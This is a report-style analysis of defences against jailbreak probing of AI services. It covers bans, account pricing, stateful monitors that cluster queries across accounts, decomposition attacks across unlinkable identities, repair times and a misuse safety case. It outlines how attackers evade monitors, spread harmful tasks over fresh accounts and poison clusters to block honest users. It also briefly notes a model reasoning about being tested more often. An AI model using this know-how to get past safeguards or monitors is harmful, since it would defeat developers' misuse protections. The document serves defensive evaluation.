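Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each six-month period. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year. An earlier edition, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), gives 690,000 for the first half of 2025. The table also shows appeals for three of the periods, including the one covered by Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

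| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These figures show that Anthropic bans accounts on a large scale, but not whether the bans stop anyone. The totals cover all violations, including use from unsupported countries, and do not separate out probing. They also count accounts rather than people, so an operator who loses 66,000 accounts and replaces every one adds 66,000 to the total. The number of bans can therefore rise because enforcement has improved or because banned operators keep coming back.

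The appeals give only a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, the number of bans Anthropic overturned was 0.4% of the number it imposed, but there were only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would be about 1.2 million mistaken bans. That is probably far too high, since people who have done nothing wrong have much more reason to appeal than the operators of bulk accounts. But some honest users surely give up, so the true number may be well above the 42,000 bans that were overturned. The success rate of appeals also roughly tripled between the last two periods, which may mean that the larger wave of bans caught more innocent people, or that Anthropic became more willing to reverse its decisions.

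A wrongly banned customer can lose a tool they need for work while they wait for a decision on their appeal. Anthropic lets people it has banned for violating its usage policy log in to appeal and, on most consumer plans, to export or delete their data. Some honest users are blocked before they can reach an appeal. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Paid for ChatGPT Plus, but I’m blocked from using Codex*, a paying customer in Vietnam describes failing a phone check because the system had detected suspicious behaviour from similar numbers. Support staff suggested opening another account with a different number. This is one person's account, but it shows how a measure against bulk registration can block people because of what others with similar numbers did, and even push them to open the extra accounts it is meant to prevent.

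OpenAI makes a modest claim for bans. It expects people who want to misuse its models for biological weapons to try "persistent probing", and it relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans to create meaningful friction". A developer could measure the friction that bans add by giving the same red team the same task with bans switched on and off, and comparing the number of accounts, queries and days it needed. UK AISI's test doesn't allow this comparison because its accounts were exempt from bans.

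A developer could also copy Thomas and colleagues by buying accounts for its own service. The cost that bans add to each query is the price of an account divided by the number of probing queries it lasts. At $0.26 and ten queries, that is 2.6 cents, about 50 times the query fee in UK AISI's test. If the price falls or accounts last longer, the developer's defences have weakened, even if it is banning a record number of accounts. Within a month, Google disabled 68% of the accounts that Thomas and colleagues first bought, yet merchants went on selling them. The ban rate alone would have made the enforcement look much more effective than the price did.

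### Practice outside the service

Rate limits and bans affect only queries to the live service, so a prober can practise on a downloadable model without using up any accounts. Suppose this practice replaces 650,000 of the 660,000 queries. Without a ban rule, the prober could send the remaining 10,000 from one account in ten days, at 1,000 a day. If the service flags half of them and bans each account after five flags, the prober would use up 1,000 accounts, which cost about $260 at the US price of a text message.

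Models trained on another model's answers may make this practice more realistic, since they imitate that model's behaviour, but they don't copy the separate classifiers around it. Anthropic is more worried that such copies will lack safeguards altogether and that their makers will release them openly. Anyone with a sufficiently capable copy could then get prohibited answers from it without querying the original service.

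## Linking queries across accounts

Rate limits and bans apply to individual accounts, so they work poorly against a prober who can get thousands of accounts. A service can instead compare queries across accounts. Someone searching for a bypass usually sends many versions of the same request, and these resemble each other whichever account they come from. If the service recognizes the resemblance, it can connect new queries to earlier ones even after the prober switches accounts.

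### Detectors for images

This approach began with image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. An attacker can often make a program mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Attackers who can't see inside the program typically find such a change by sending it thousands of slightly different versions of one picture.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) presents a detector for such series. The detector converts each picture into a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for pictures that look alike, and stores the lists separately for each account. For every new picture, it finds the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the service closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1%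 of ordinary pictures would trigger it.

Two common attacks still succeeded every time, but one set off 6,377 detections on average and the other 288. The attacker would have lost an account with each detection. Replacing the accounts would cost about $1,660 for the first attack and $75 for the second, at $0.26 per account, the price of a US text-message check. In both cases an account lasted about 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier pictures for its comparison, so it reacted almost as soon as it could. But an attacker with plenty of accounts could still send about 50 queries from each before the detector reacted.

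*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) removed this allowance by comparing each picture with those from all accounts. The detector computes short codes, called hashes, from parts of each picture. Similar pictures share many hashes, but nobody can recover a picture from a hash. When a new picture shares too many hashes with an earlier one, the service rejects the query, whoever sent it. Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries, and no attack succeeded when it rejected every query it detected. Against Chen and colleagues' detector, attackers who continued after the first detection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

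*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) recounts how attackers in 2023 defeated detectors that look for similar queries by adapting their queries to them. It also reports that Blacklight, one such detector, wrongly flagged only 0.16% of varied photographs from a standard collection, but 17% of night-time aerial pictures and 25% of pictures taken from successive film frames. Some honest users have pictures that are naturally alike, and the detector can mistake this similarity for an attack.

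Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a limit on what such detectors can achieve at a given false-positive rate. In the simplest version of their model, all possible pictures lie along a line that the detector has divided into equal boxes. Each ordinary picture usually falls into a box of its own. The detector flags a query if it lands in the same box as an earlier one. Then:

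detection rate ≤ 1 − (chance that a variation leaves the box) × (1 − false-positive rate)

If the attacker's random variations have a standard deviation of half the box's width, 32% of them leave the box, so a detector with no false positives catches at most 68%. If the attacker doubles the standard deviation, 62% leave the box and the limit falls to 38%. Accepting a false-positive rate of 10% raises that limit only to 44%. But larger variations make each reply less informative about the boundary's exact position, so the attacker needs more queries.

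### Why text is harder

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same idea is harder to apply to language models. People can express one request in completely different words, so a detector has to compare meanings. Honest users also send similar requests all the time. Thousands of students may ask about the same chapter the night before an exam, so the detector has to determine whether a group of similar requests is harmful. And because attackers can use many accounts, it has to keep track of everyone's traffic.

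Some attackers use several accounts for decomposition attacks rather than probing. They split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, get an answer to each part, and combine the answers themselves. Researchers designed most stateful detectors for text to catch these attacks, and later found that some of the detectors also catch probing.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) addresses decomposition within a single account. In its tests, harmful tasks succeeded 37% of the time when spread over separate conversations, compared with 19% in a single message. Experts list the components that various harmful projects require, and the paper's monitor records each one that the model supplies to a user. It flags the user once they have received enough of the components for any one project. The records never expire, so a user can't hide them among thousands of harmless conversations. But the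 paper assumes that the attacker stays on one account and leaves the case of several accounts to future work.

At the other extreme, *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no account information. It trains a small model to recognize parts of the same harmful task even when they look very different. A second model, without this training, helps avoid mistaking honest people with similar interests for a coordinated attack. TwinGate recognized more than 76% of harmful aims and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. It did much worse in a later, harder test, described below.

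### How a monitor can compare users

Davis Brown and colleagues published the most detailed design for comparing users in May 2026, in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Their monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor, which is a language model with written instructions, reads the request and the conversation so far and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
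2. An embedding model converts the text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists.
3. The monitor compares this list with the average list of each existing cluster, a group of similar conversations from any account. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. The cluster stores its suspicious conversations in order of their scores, without duplicates.
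5. A second language model reviews the request if it is fairly suspicious by itself, or if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a set total. The second model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier conversations and decides whether to allow it.

Suppose the standard monitor refuses a request at a score of 0.8, and a cluster triggers a review when its five highest scores add up to 2. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.4, would all pass a stateless monitor. If they are grouped in one cluster, the fifth triggers a review, and the second model evaluates all five together.

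Clustering also saves time. If a million earlier conversations form 5,000 clusters, the monitor makes 5,000 comparisons for a new request instead of a million. The second model reads few requests, so only about 1% of all requests take noticeably longer.

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid decomposition attacks on cybersecurity exercises among ordinary conversations about programming and web browsing. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

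| Ordinary conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Ordinary conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, stricter setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful, stricter setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor did better at every comparable setting and caught attacks up to about 30% earlier. But both monitors refused many honest users. With 272 attack conversations and 27,200 ordinary ones, a false-positive rate of 1.47% means that about 400 ordinary conversations included a refusal, more than the number of attack conversations. On a real service, attacks are probably far rarer than one conversation in 100. If the service had ten million ordinary conversations a day, the same rate would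 lead to refusals in 147,000 of them.

Some of these false positives come from choices a developer could change. The second model's instructions deliberately favour refusal, and the test treated security exercises as prohibited so that it would have something to detect. The monitor's dependence on traffic volume is harder to fix. Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage shrinks when ordinary traffic becomes very large, and the traffic in their largest test was small compared with that of a popular chatbot.

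For two months, six red teamers attacked successive versions of the monitor, making more than 100,000 attempts from 1,159 user IDs. Unlike outsiders, they could see the suspicion scores and clusters. Their attacks revealed that the monitor sometimes put related requests into different clusters and kept ambiguous examples for so long that they caused false positives. The final version checks each request against several related clusters and gives the second model only the most suspicious evidence.

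The red teamers also tried ordinary jailbreaks, which the monitor was not built to catch. It flagged them increasingly often as related attempts accumulated across sessions, even when the red teamers switched user IDs, because people who develop a jailbreak tend to reuse variations of it. Within a single conversation, the rate rose only at first and then levelled off. The rise across sessions is the study's most useful result for a developer worried about probing, because it means that failed attempts make the next one more likely to fail. Against a stateless classifier, they take only the prober's time and fees.

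### A test against automated searches

Sabolić and colleagues tested this directly in November 2026. They built their own version of Brown and colleagues' monitor and ran two automated searches for jailbreaks against it. The first used the method behind UK AISI's test against Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. In the second, a language model repeatedly rewrote the attack. Both searches targeted 35 kinds of prohibited request, with up to 250,000 queries per kind in the first and 9,600 in the second. The researchers did not adapt either search to deal with a stateful monitor.

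| | Stateless classifier alone | With the stateful monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Success of UK AISI's method | 77% | 0% |
| Success of the rewriting method | 80% | 9% |
| Ordinary queries blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

In this version, the second model reviews a cluster as soon as it contains five queries. If it judges the cluster harmful, the monitor refuses every later query that lands there. An automated search sends many similar queries, so nearly all of them soon land in blocked clusters. The prober then gets the same refusal every time and learns nothing more about the boundary.

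The tenfold rise in false positives is a serious drawback. On a service with ten million ordinary queries a day, the number of wrongly blocked queries would rise from 35,000 to 350,000. These blocks would also fall unevenly, because anyone who asks about a topic in a blocked cluster would be refused each time. Sabolić and colleagues think better instructions for the second model could lower the rate. They used general-purpose models throughout, and classifiers trained for the task might do better.

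The success rates and false-positive rates come from separate runs. The runs that measured success contained no ordinary traffic, which probably made the attack clusters easier to recognize. Brown and colleagues' monitor caught fewer attacks when they added more ordinary conversations, so the fall to 0% may be too optimistic for a busy service.

When Sabolić and colleagues adapted the searches to the monitor, success rates rose again, to as much as 100%. The fall to 0% therefore applies only to existing software, not to a prober who knows about the monitor and has time to prepare. Existing software still matters, since many attackers can run a published program but few can redesign one. But a developer who reports only the result for unmodified searches leaves out the attackers most likely to get through.

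### Blocks that fall on other users

A monitor that refuses requests because of what other people have asked also gives attackers a way to disrupt the service. In Sabolić and colleagues' test, an attacker who controlled 250 queries, or 0.1% of all traffic, could raise the false-positive rate by 5.2 percentage points by getting ordinary topics blocked. That works out to around 13,000 additional refusals of honest queries out of about 250,000 total queries, or about 50 for each query the attacker sent. An attacker who always chose the busiest available topic would have raised the rate by 9.4 points.

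Entering wrong passwords on purpose locks out one person, but here an attacker can cut off everyone who asks about a subject. A competitor or a vandal might do this for its own sake. A prober might do it so that a flood of complaints leads the developer to loosen the monitor or switch it off.

The damage depends on what the system does after it judges a cluster harmful. If it blocks the whole cluster, it also blocks the honest users in it. In Brown and colleagues' original design, the second model decides on each request, so it may still allow a plainly harmless question grouped with suspicious ones. Sabolić and colleagues did not test whether this limits the damage. A developer could also let blocks expire after a few hours, but a prober could then resume the search.

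### When the service can't link fresh accounts

Better models might improve the monitors described so far, but Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that monitoring for decomposition attacks has a limit that no improvement in the monitor can remove. The lead author also led the work on TwinGate.

Suppose three new accounts each ask for a different piece of software, and the three pieces together make a harmful program. The accounts could belong to one attacker or to three strangers. The service's records are identical in both cases, because the attacker combines the pieces outside the service. A monitor that relies only on those records must treat the two cases alike, so it either lets the attacker succeed or refuses at least one of the strangers.

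To show that the problem isn't poor detection, Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal service. It has unlimited computing power, remembers every request, knows which accounts it can link, and knows exactly what each answer would contribute to each harmful task. It lacks only the knowledge of who will combine the answers. They then assume that:

- every part of the harmful task is permissible by itself, and honest users ask for the same parts
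- the attacker can send requests from fresh accounts that the service can't link
- nothing the service can see distinguishes the attacker's request for a part from an honest user's
- the attacker can try again after a refusal and learns each time whether the service allowed the request.

Take a task with three parts, which 50, 20 and 10 honest users also request. The service can stop the attack by withholding any one part, so it should choose the third, which the fewest honest users want. To stop the attack for certain, it has to refuse all 10 of them, or 12.5% of the 80 honest requests. If it may refuse only 1%, it can withhold the third part only 8% of the time, and the attack succeeds 92% of the time. In general, for a single attempt:

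lowest possible attack success = 1 − (share of honest requests refused) / (share of honest requests for the least requested part)

Retries make the result worse for the service. An attacker who keeps trying will get past random refusals, as with random extra checks. The service therefore has to keep refusing, so honest users who try again are also refused several times. With the limit still at 1% of honest requests, the lowest possible attack success rate in this example rises from 92% with one attempt to 96% with two and 98.4% with five.

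Part of this rise comes from counting every refused retry separately. Sun and colleagues also derive a version that counts each honest user once, and only if all of that user's attempts fail. In that version, attack success stays at 92% regardless of the number of retries. So when honest and harmful requests look alike, most attacks succeed even without retries.

Retries matter more when the service has information that helps it tell attackers from honest users. If honest requests for a part keep coming from the same accounts while the attacker uses new ones, the service can allow the familiar accounts and refuse the new ones. In Sun and colleagues' simulations of this favourable case, the ideal service stopped every single-attempt attack and refused only about 0.8% of honest requests. When honest users also came from new accounts, stopping every attack meant refusing 17.5% of honest requests.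 But even in the favourable case, when the service could refuse at most 1% of honest requests, attack success rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

Sun and colleagues also tested existing designs on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of software. They compared ten policies, including one with no defence and one with perfect knowledge of what each request would provide. A design could refuse at most 1% of the honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Among the realistic designs that stayed within both limits in the main test, the best let 97.6% of attacks succeed at the first attempt. TwinGate and a monitor modelled on Brown and colleagues' stopped no attacks.

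Brown and colleagues' monitor caught 65.8% of attacks, but in a different kind of test. They accepted a false-positive rate of 1.47%, and their ordinary traffic consisted of general programming and browsing. Sun and colleagues filled their ordinary traffic with honest requests for exactly what the attacker needed, and chose at random which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker. The monitor could recognize requests for the relevant pieces of software, but because of the random choice, no monitor could have told which ones were the attacker's.

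The tests therefore show what would happen if the assumptions held, but they don't measure how often the assumptions hold. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that public data don't show who combines answers or how reliably companies can link accounts. If hardly any honest users want a particular part, the service can refuse it with little inconvenience to them.

The argument also applies less directly to probing. A prober has to send requests that resemble prohibited ones, and hardly any honest users send hundreds of variations of such a request, so the service can use this pattern to tell them apart. This is why the monitor in Sabolić and colleagues' test could stop both unmodified searches almost completely. An adapted search makes its queries harder to recognize as a group, but no one has proved that the defender must lose.

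### Ways out and their effect on privacy

Sun and colleagues name three kinds of remedy. The service can obtain evidence that doesn't come from the requests themselves, such as reliable identity checks, payment records, an account's reputation or proof of who receives an answer. It can also make fresh accounts or retries expensive. Or it can restrict what people can do with the answers, by giving some capabilities only to authorized users or running generated code in a closed environment. They note that these measures make the service harder to use and that attackers will try to evade them too.

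Linking queries also affects the privacy of people who have done nothing suspicious. A stateful monitor has to keep some record of everyone's queries, because there is no way to tell in advance which ones belong together, whereas a stateless classifier can discard a conversation as soon as it has classified it. Chen and colleagues warned that storing queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks, and they kept compressed lists of numbers rather than whole pictures. Blacklight needs only hashes and deletes its records every day or two.

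Developers have fewer ways to limit what they keep for text than for images, because hashes can match pictures that share the same parts but not differently worded questions that mean the same thing. In Brown and colleagues' design, the second model also has to read extracts from other people's conversations. A service could give it summaries instead. Sabolić and colleagues tested a monitor whose second model reads only summaries. It also reduced the success of UK AISI's unmodified method to 0%, but it still needed the original queries for grouping.

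How long the service needs to keep its records depends on the attack. Suppose it reviews a cluster when five similar queries arrive within two days, and deletes everything older. A prober who needed 660,000 similar queries and never sent more than four in two days would take about 900 years, so keeping records briefly is enough to catch a prober whose queries stay in one cluster. But the tasks in Sun and colleagues' test had only about four parts on average. An attacker who sent four requests three days apart would finish in nine days, and the service would never have two of them on record at once. A developer can therefore justify keeping records for a few days as protection against probing, but would need to keep them for months to have much chance of catching slow decomposition attacks.

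Stronger identity checks would let the service link a person's queries more reliably, but the service would then know who asked each question. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as one possible remedy. Such a credential could let customers prove they hold only one account without revealing their names. The service would still have to store their queries long enough to compare them, and a detailed series of questions can sometimes identify a person even without a name.

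## Changing the boundary and stating how long it will hold

Rate limits, bans and account linking make searching for a bypass slower and more expensive, but someone may still find one. The developer then has to notice the bypass and change the safeguard, while attackers start looking for another.

Suppose attackers take F days on average to find a bypass, and the developer then takes R days to detect and fix it. Each cycle lasts F + R days, and the system is open for R of them:

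share of time open = R / (F + R)

If F is 30 days and R is 3 days, the system is open 9% of the time. Ten attackers who search independently and share what they find would cut F to 3 days, which would leave the system open half the time. To get back to 9%, the developer would have to detect and fix each bypass in about seven hours.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the developer eventually notices every bypass. If it never notices one in ten, attackers will take about 11 months on average to find a bypass that stays open, or 57 days if ten of them work together. This is a realistic danger because the classifier that should block a harmful exchange is often also what alerts the developer to it. An input that gets past the classifier triggers no alert, so the developer has to learn about it from a later analysis of stored conversations, a bounty report or a public post.

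Stored conversations may not go back far enough to show everyone who used a bypass. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days for Fable 5 and comparable models. If a developer with that limit learns of a bypass 40 days after it was first used, it can't look up who used it in the first ten days.

The formula also assumes that attackers start from scratch after each repair. If a repair blocks only the reported wording, they may need three days to find a variation instead of 30 days to find something new. If half the repairs are this narrow, F falls to 16.5 days on average and the system is open 15% of the time.

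Finally, the formula treats all open days alike. Being open for 9% of a year could mean eleven periods of three days each, which would repeatedly interrupt someone who needs months of help but not someone who needs a single answer. In its threat model for GPT-5.6, OpenAI expects that making a biological weapon would require tailored help with many steps, and that a serious cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges. OpenAI argues that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of exchanges. That is true only if a failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. An attacker who can retry each exchange, with a 10% chance of success each time, needs about 1,000 attempts to complete 100 exchanges.

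### Ways to change the boundary

The quickest repair is to block the reported input and close copies of it. Retraining a classifier takes more work but can also stop variations. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared five repair methods. Each method started with one successful example from each of six known kinds of attack. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations of each kind for the method to learn from.

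The best method retrained the classifier that screens requests. It cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack to less than 1/240 of its earlier level, and that of modified versions to less than 1/15. Without the extra variations, about 12% of all the attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3% with them. Filters that look for particular patterns of text also worked well against the original attacks, but they lost much more of their effect than the classifier did when the attacks were modified.

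An attacker who guesses blindly needs 15 times as many attempts when the success rate is 15 times lower. A real attacker might do better, because Peng and colleagues chose their modified attacks in advance. They warn that people who know how a developer makes its repairs may be able to design attacks that get past those repairs. They also assumed that the developer could recognize successful attacks afterwards, so their results don't cover bypasses that nobody notices. The retrained classifier caused few additional refusals of harmless requests, probably in part because the researchers trained and tested it on the same collection of requests.

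A developer can also replace a whole stage or the model itself. A new stage misses different inputs, so old bypasses may stop working, but it has weaknesses nobody has looked for. A newer model isn't always stricter. On OpenAI's test of the most dangerous biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers 5.7% of the time before any classifier acted, compared with 4.2% for GPT-5.5. It also wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless biology requests, down from 8.3%.

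The next model moved in the opposite direction on cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure they haven't started working again in a new version. These checks take few resources and are worth running, but they can find only problems that are already known.

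If a developer retrains several layers on the same reported attacks, the layers may start to miss the same new attacks. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make this less likely.

The developer could also limit how long an unnoticed bypass lasts by changing the safeguard on a schedule, whether or not anyone has reported a bypass. In the example where the developer misses one bypass in ten, without scheduled changes the system stays open permanently once attackers find a bypass that the developer misses. If the developer replaced the safeguard every 90 days, the system would be open about 19% of the time, assuming each replacement closes all existing bypasses.

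Whether scheduled changes also slow the search depends on how the attacker searches. An attacker who needs 30 days to learn a boundary will never finish if it changes completely every 20 days. A blind guesser loses nothing, because each guess has the same chance of success before and after the change. In practice, attackers probably keep much of what they have learned. OpenAI notes that the outside red teamers it hires don't start from scratch with each new model, and that many build up their knowledge and techniques over time.

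### How long repairs take in practice

Developers have published very little about repair times. The best-documented case is the bypass of Fable 5 that Amazon researchers reported. Anthropic suspended the model on June 12, 2026, three days after its release, and restored access on July 1 with a new classifier. Those 19 days include the repair, discussions with the government and a review by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Miami Herald reports that the centre tested and approved the new safeguards before the government lifted its export controls.

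Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If attempts were independent, an attacker could still expect to get through once in every 100 or more attempts, though Anthropic says the answers in those cases aren't detailed enough to help with an attack. The change also made the model refuse more harmless coding and debugging requests.

A developer can fix every reported bypass and still face new ones, as happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak worked on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after the company strengthened its safeguards. UK AISI still kept finding other universal jailbreaks, often within hours. If such a team needed eight hours to find each bypass and OpenAI needed three days to fix it, the system would be open to that team 90% of the time. An outsider without the institute's special access would probably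 need longer to find a bypass.

For the GPT-5.5 bypass, outsiders don't know R, because UK AISI was unable to verify OpenAI's fix.

A developer can't start repairing a flaw until somebody reports it. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) listed an Anthropic bounty for universal jailbreaks, while Google's programme for reporting abuse excluded jailbreaks. A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

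A short bounty can measure how hard a bypass is to find, but it does little to bring in reports of bypasses found at other times. Anthropic's May 2025 programme was open for only about a week, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, though the company also announced a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks. Since July 2026, anyone has been able to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

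Both companies have since prepared for faster responses. OpenAI runs a rapid-response programme around the clock, and Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels at all hours. Anthropic's draft 0-to-4 severity scale for cyber jailbreaks lets assessors raise the score when no quick fix is available. Neither company's announcement gives a typical repair time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to publish the time to fix for each model, which would let outsiders estimate R.

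A developer should not assume the person who reports a bypass is the only one who knows it. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes the same problem in ordinary software, where vendors often get up to 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. Security expert Himanshu Anand argues that this practice wrongly assumes that nobody else has noticed the flaw and that attackers need days or weeks to exploit a patch. Attackers can't download the patch for a hosted AI service, but they can resend an old bypass, see that it no longer works and start varying it.

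### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A developer that wants to release a model must turn such measurements into an argument about harm. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes between safety cases based on what a model can't do and those based on safeguards that control what it can do.

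*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives a case of the second kind for an imaginary developer. Three of the six authors work at UK AISI. The case considers novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer must show that its safeguarded assistant doesn't raise the expected harm above a chosen threshold.

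Experts first write a set of harmful requests that such a novice would probably make. Red teamers then try to get answers, and the developer plots the number of answers each red teamer obtains against the time spent. The red teamers can take the requests in any order and use anything a novice could obtain, including jailbreaks sold online. Clymer and colleagues want red teamers to earn more when they succeed and to own no shares in the developer, since a successful attack could delay a release.

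In the main test, the developer tells red teamers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. It doesn't actually close accounts, because red teamers who keep losing them have less time to look for bypasses. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. This makes the results less erratic, but time is a poor measure of how much a ban hinders attackers if they can buy ready-made accounts in bulk. In that case, the developer would also need to count the money attackers spend.

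The next step, which Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model, converts the added time into harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

The chance of success depends on how long a person keeps trying, so the average is taken over how long different people are willing to try. In the model, safeguards add a delay. Someone who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to get r answers from an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the same person needs r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards.

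In an example with invented numbers, ten people a year make an attempt, and those who persist long enough have a 5% chance of success.

| | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 200 | 1% | 0.005 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 60 | 10% | 0.05 |

The uplift, or increase over the first row, is 0.245 successes a year without safeguards and 0.045 with them, so the safeguards remove about 82% of the added risk. (The paper's formula for the first row mistakenly contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant. Used as written, the formula would make a safeguarded assistant appear to reduce risk.) This result depends heavily on how long people will persist, which experts have to guess. If 30% would keep going for 60 days, the uplift with safeguards would more than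 triple, to 0.145.

The imaginary developer retrains its model and classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. It keeps testing after release and promises that if the risk approaches the threshold, it will bring the risk down within a month, restricting access if necessary. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices need time to make use of the jailbreak.

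The three-month figure comes from example settings, not from data. The simulation also covers only one failure. If attackers found a new bypass 30 days after each fix and the developer took another 30 days to fix it, the system would be vulnerable half the time, and the simulation doesn't show whether that would be acceptable.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but they think a developer can compensate with cautious estimates. Compensating is hardest for the assumption that attempts are independent, because a published universal jailbreak shortens the delay for everybody at once. The simulation accounts for this but assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't prompt more people to try, which seems doubtful.

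The case also requires red teamers to be more skilled on average than individual novices, but a novice with good attack software may do better than a skilled person working by hand. Much of the remaining evidence is expert judgment, including the choice of requests and most of the numbers in the uplift model. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they leave harms that someone could cause with only a few answers as an open problem.

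They also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which has become harder to take for granted. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it was being tested more often than GPT-5.5 did on a set of alignment tests, although it very rarely did so in simulations of ordinary use.

One of their proposals would help any developer measure how well its repairs work. When a red teamer finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several variations of it and gives each to a different red teamer. The developer can then see how often the next repair stops all the variations, and how long the red teamers take to get through again.

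### From queries to days and money

Suppose a developer's automated red team finds a universal bypass three times, independently, in 600,000 queries. The average is 200,000 queries per bypass, but with only three finds, the 95% interval runs from about 68,000 to 970,000. The developer bans accounts after five flags. The table combines the low end of the interval with other assumptions that favour the attacker, and the high end with others that favour the developer. It uses the account prices and query fees from earlier sections.

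| | Favourable to the attacker | Favourable to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per bypass | 68,000 | 970,000 |
| Share of queries flagged | 10% | 50% |
| Accounts used up | 1,360 | 97,000 |
| New accounts the attacker can open per day | 500 | 100 |
| Average time to find a bypass | 2.7 days | 970 days |
| Price per account | $0.10 | $0.26 |
| Average cost, including query fees | $170 | $25,700 |

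The developer could then claim that an attacker who buys ordinary accounts and has software like its red team's would need, on average, between 3 and 970 days and between $170 and $25,700 to find a universal bypass of the current version. If each repair takes three days, the system would be open to a universal bypass between 0.3% and 53% of the time.

The true figures probably lie between the two columns, because each column combines several assumptions that all push the estimate in the same direction. But anyone who relies on the claim for safety should plan for the attacker's column. The figures are also averages. If the search works like blind guessing, one attacker in ten will succeed with about a tenth of the average effort, which in the first column is less than seven hours and about $17. Practice on another system could reduce the time and cost further.

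Even the high end of the cost is within the $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice, so the novice in this example could afford it. If identity checks raised the price of an account to $30, even the low end would rise to about $41,000, more than the novice has.

The developer can narrow the range by testing more. If it found 30 bypasses in six million queries, the average would still be 200,000 queries per bypass, but the range would shrink to between 140,000 and 300,000. At half a dollar per thousand queries, the tests would cost about $3,000 in fees. If the developer ran them with bans switched on, it could also measure the flagged share and the price of accounts.

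The developer should say in advance what would make it withdraw the claim. For this example, good reasons would be:

- Someone starts a fresh search and finds a universal bypass within about 3,500 queries. Even in the attacker's column, the chance of this is only about 5% per search.
- Accounts become available for less than $0.10, or probers' accounts last longer than 50 queries on average.
- Stored conversations show that people used a bypass for longer than three days before the developer closed it.
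- Small changes make a repaired bypass work again.
- Someone publishes a working bypass, or software that finds one with fewer queries.
- The developer changes the model, a classifier, a threshold or the information that users see after a refusal.

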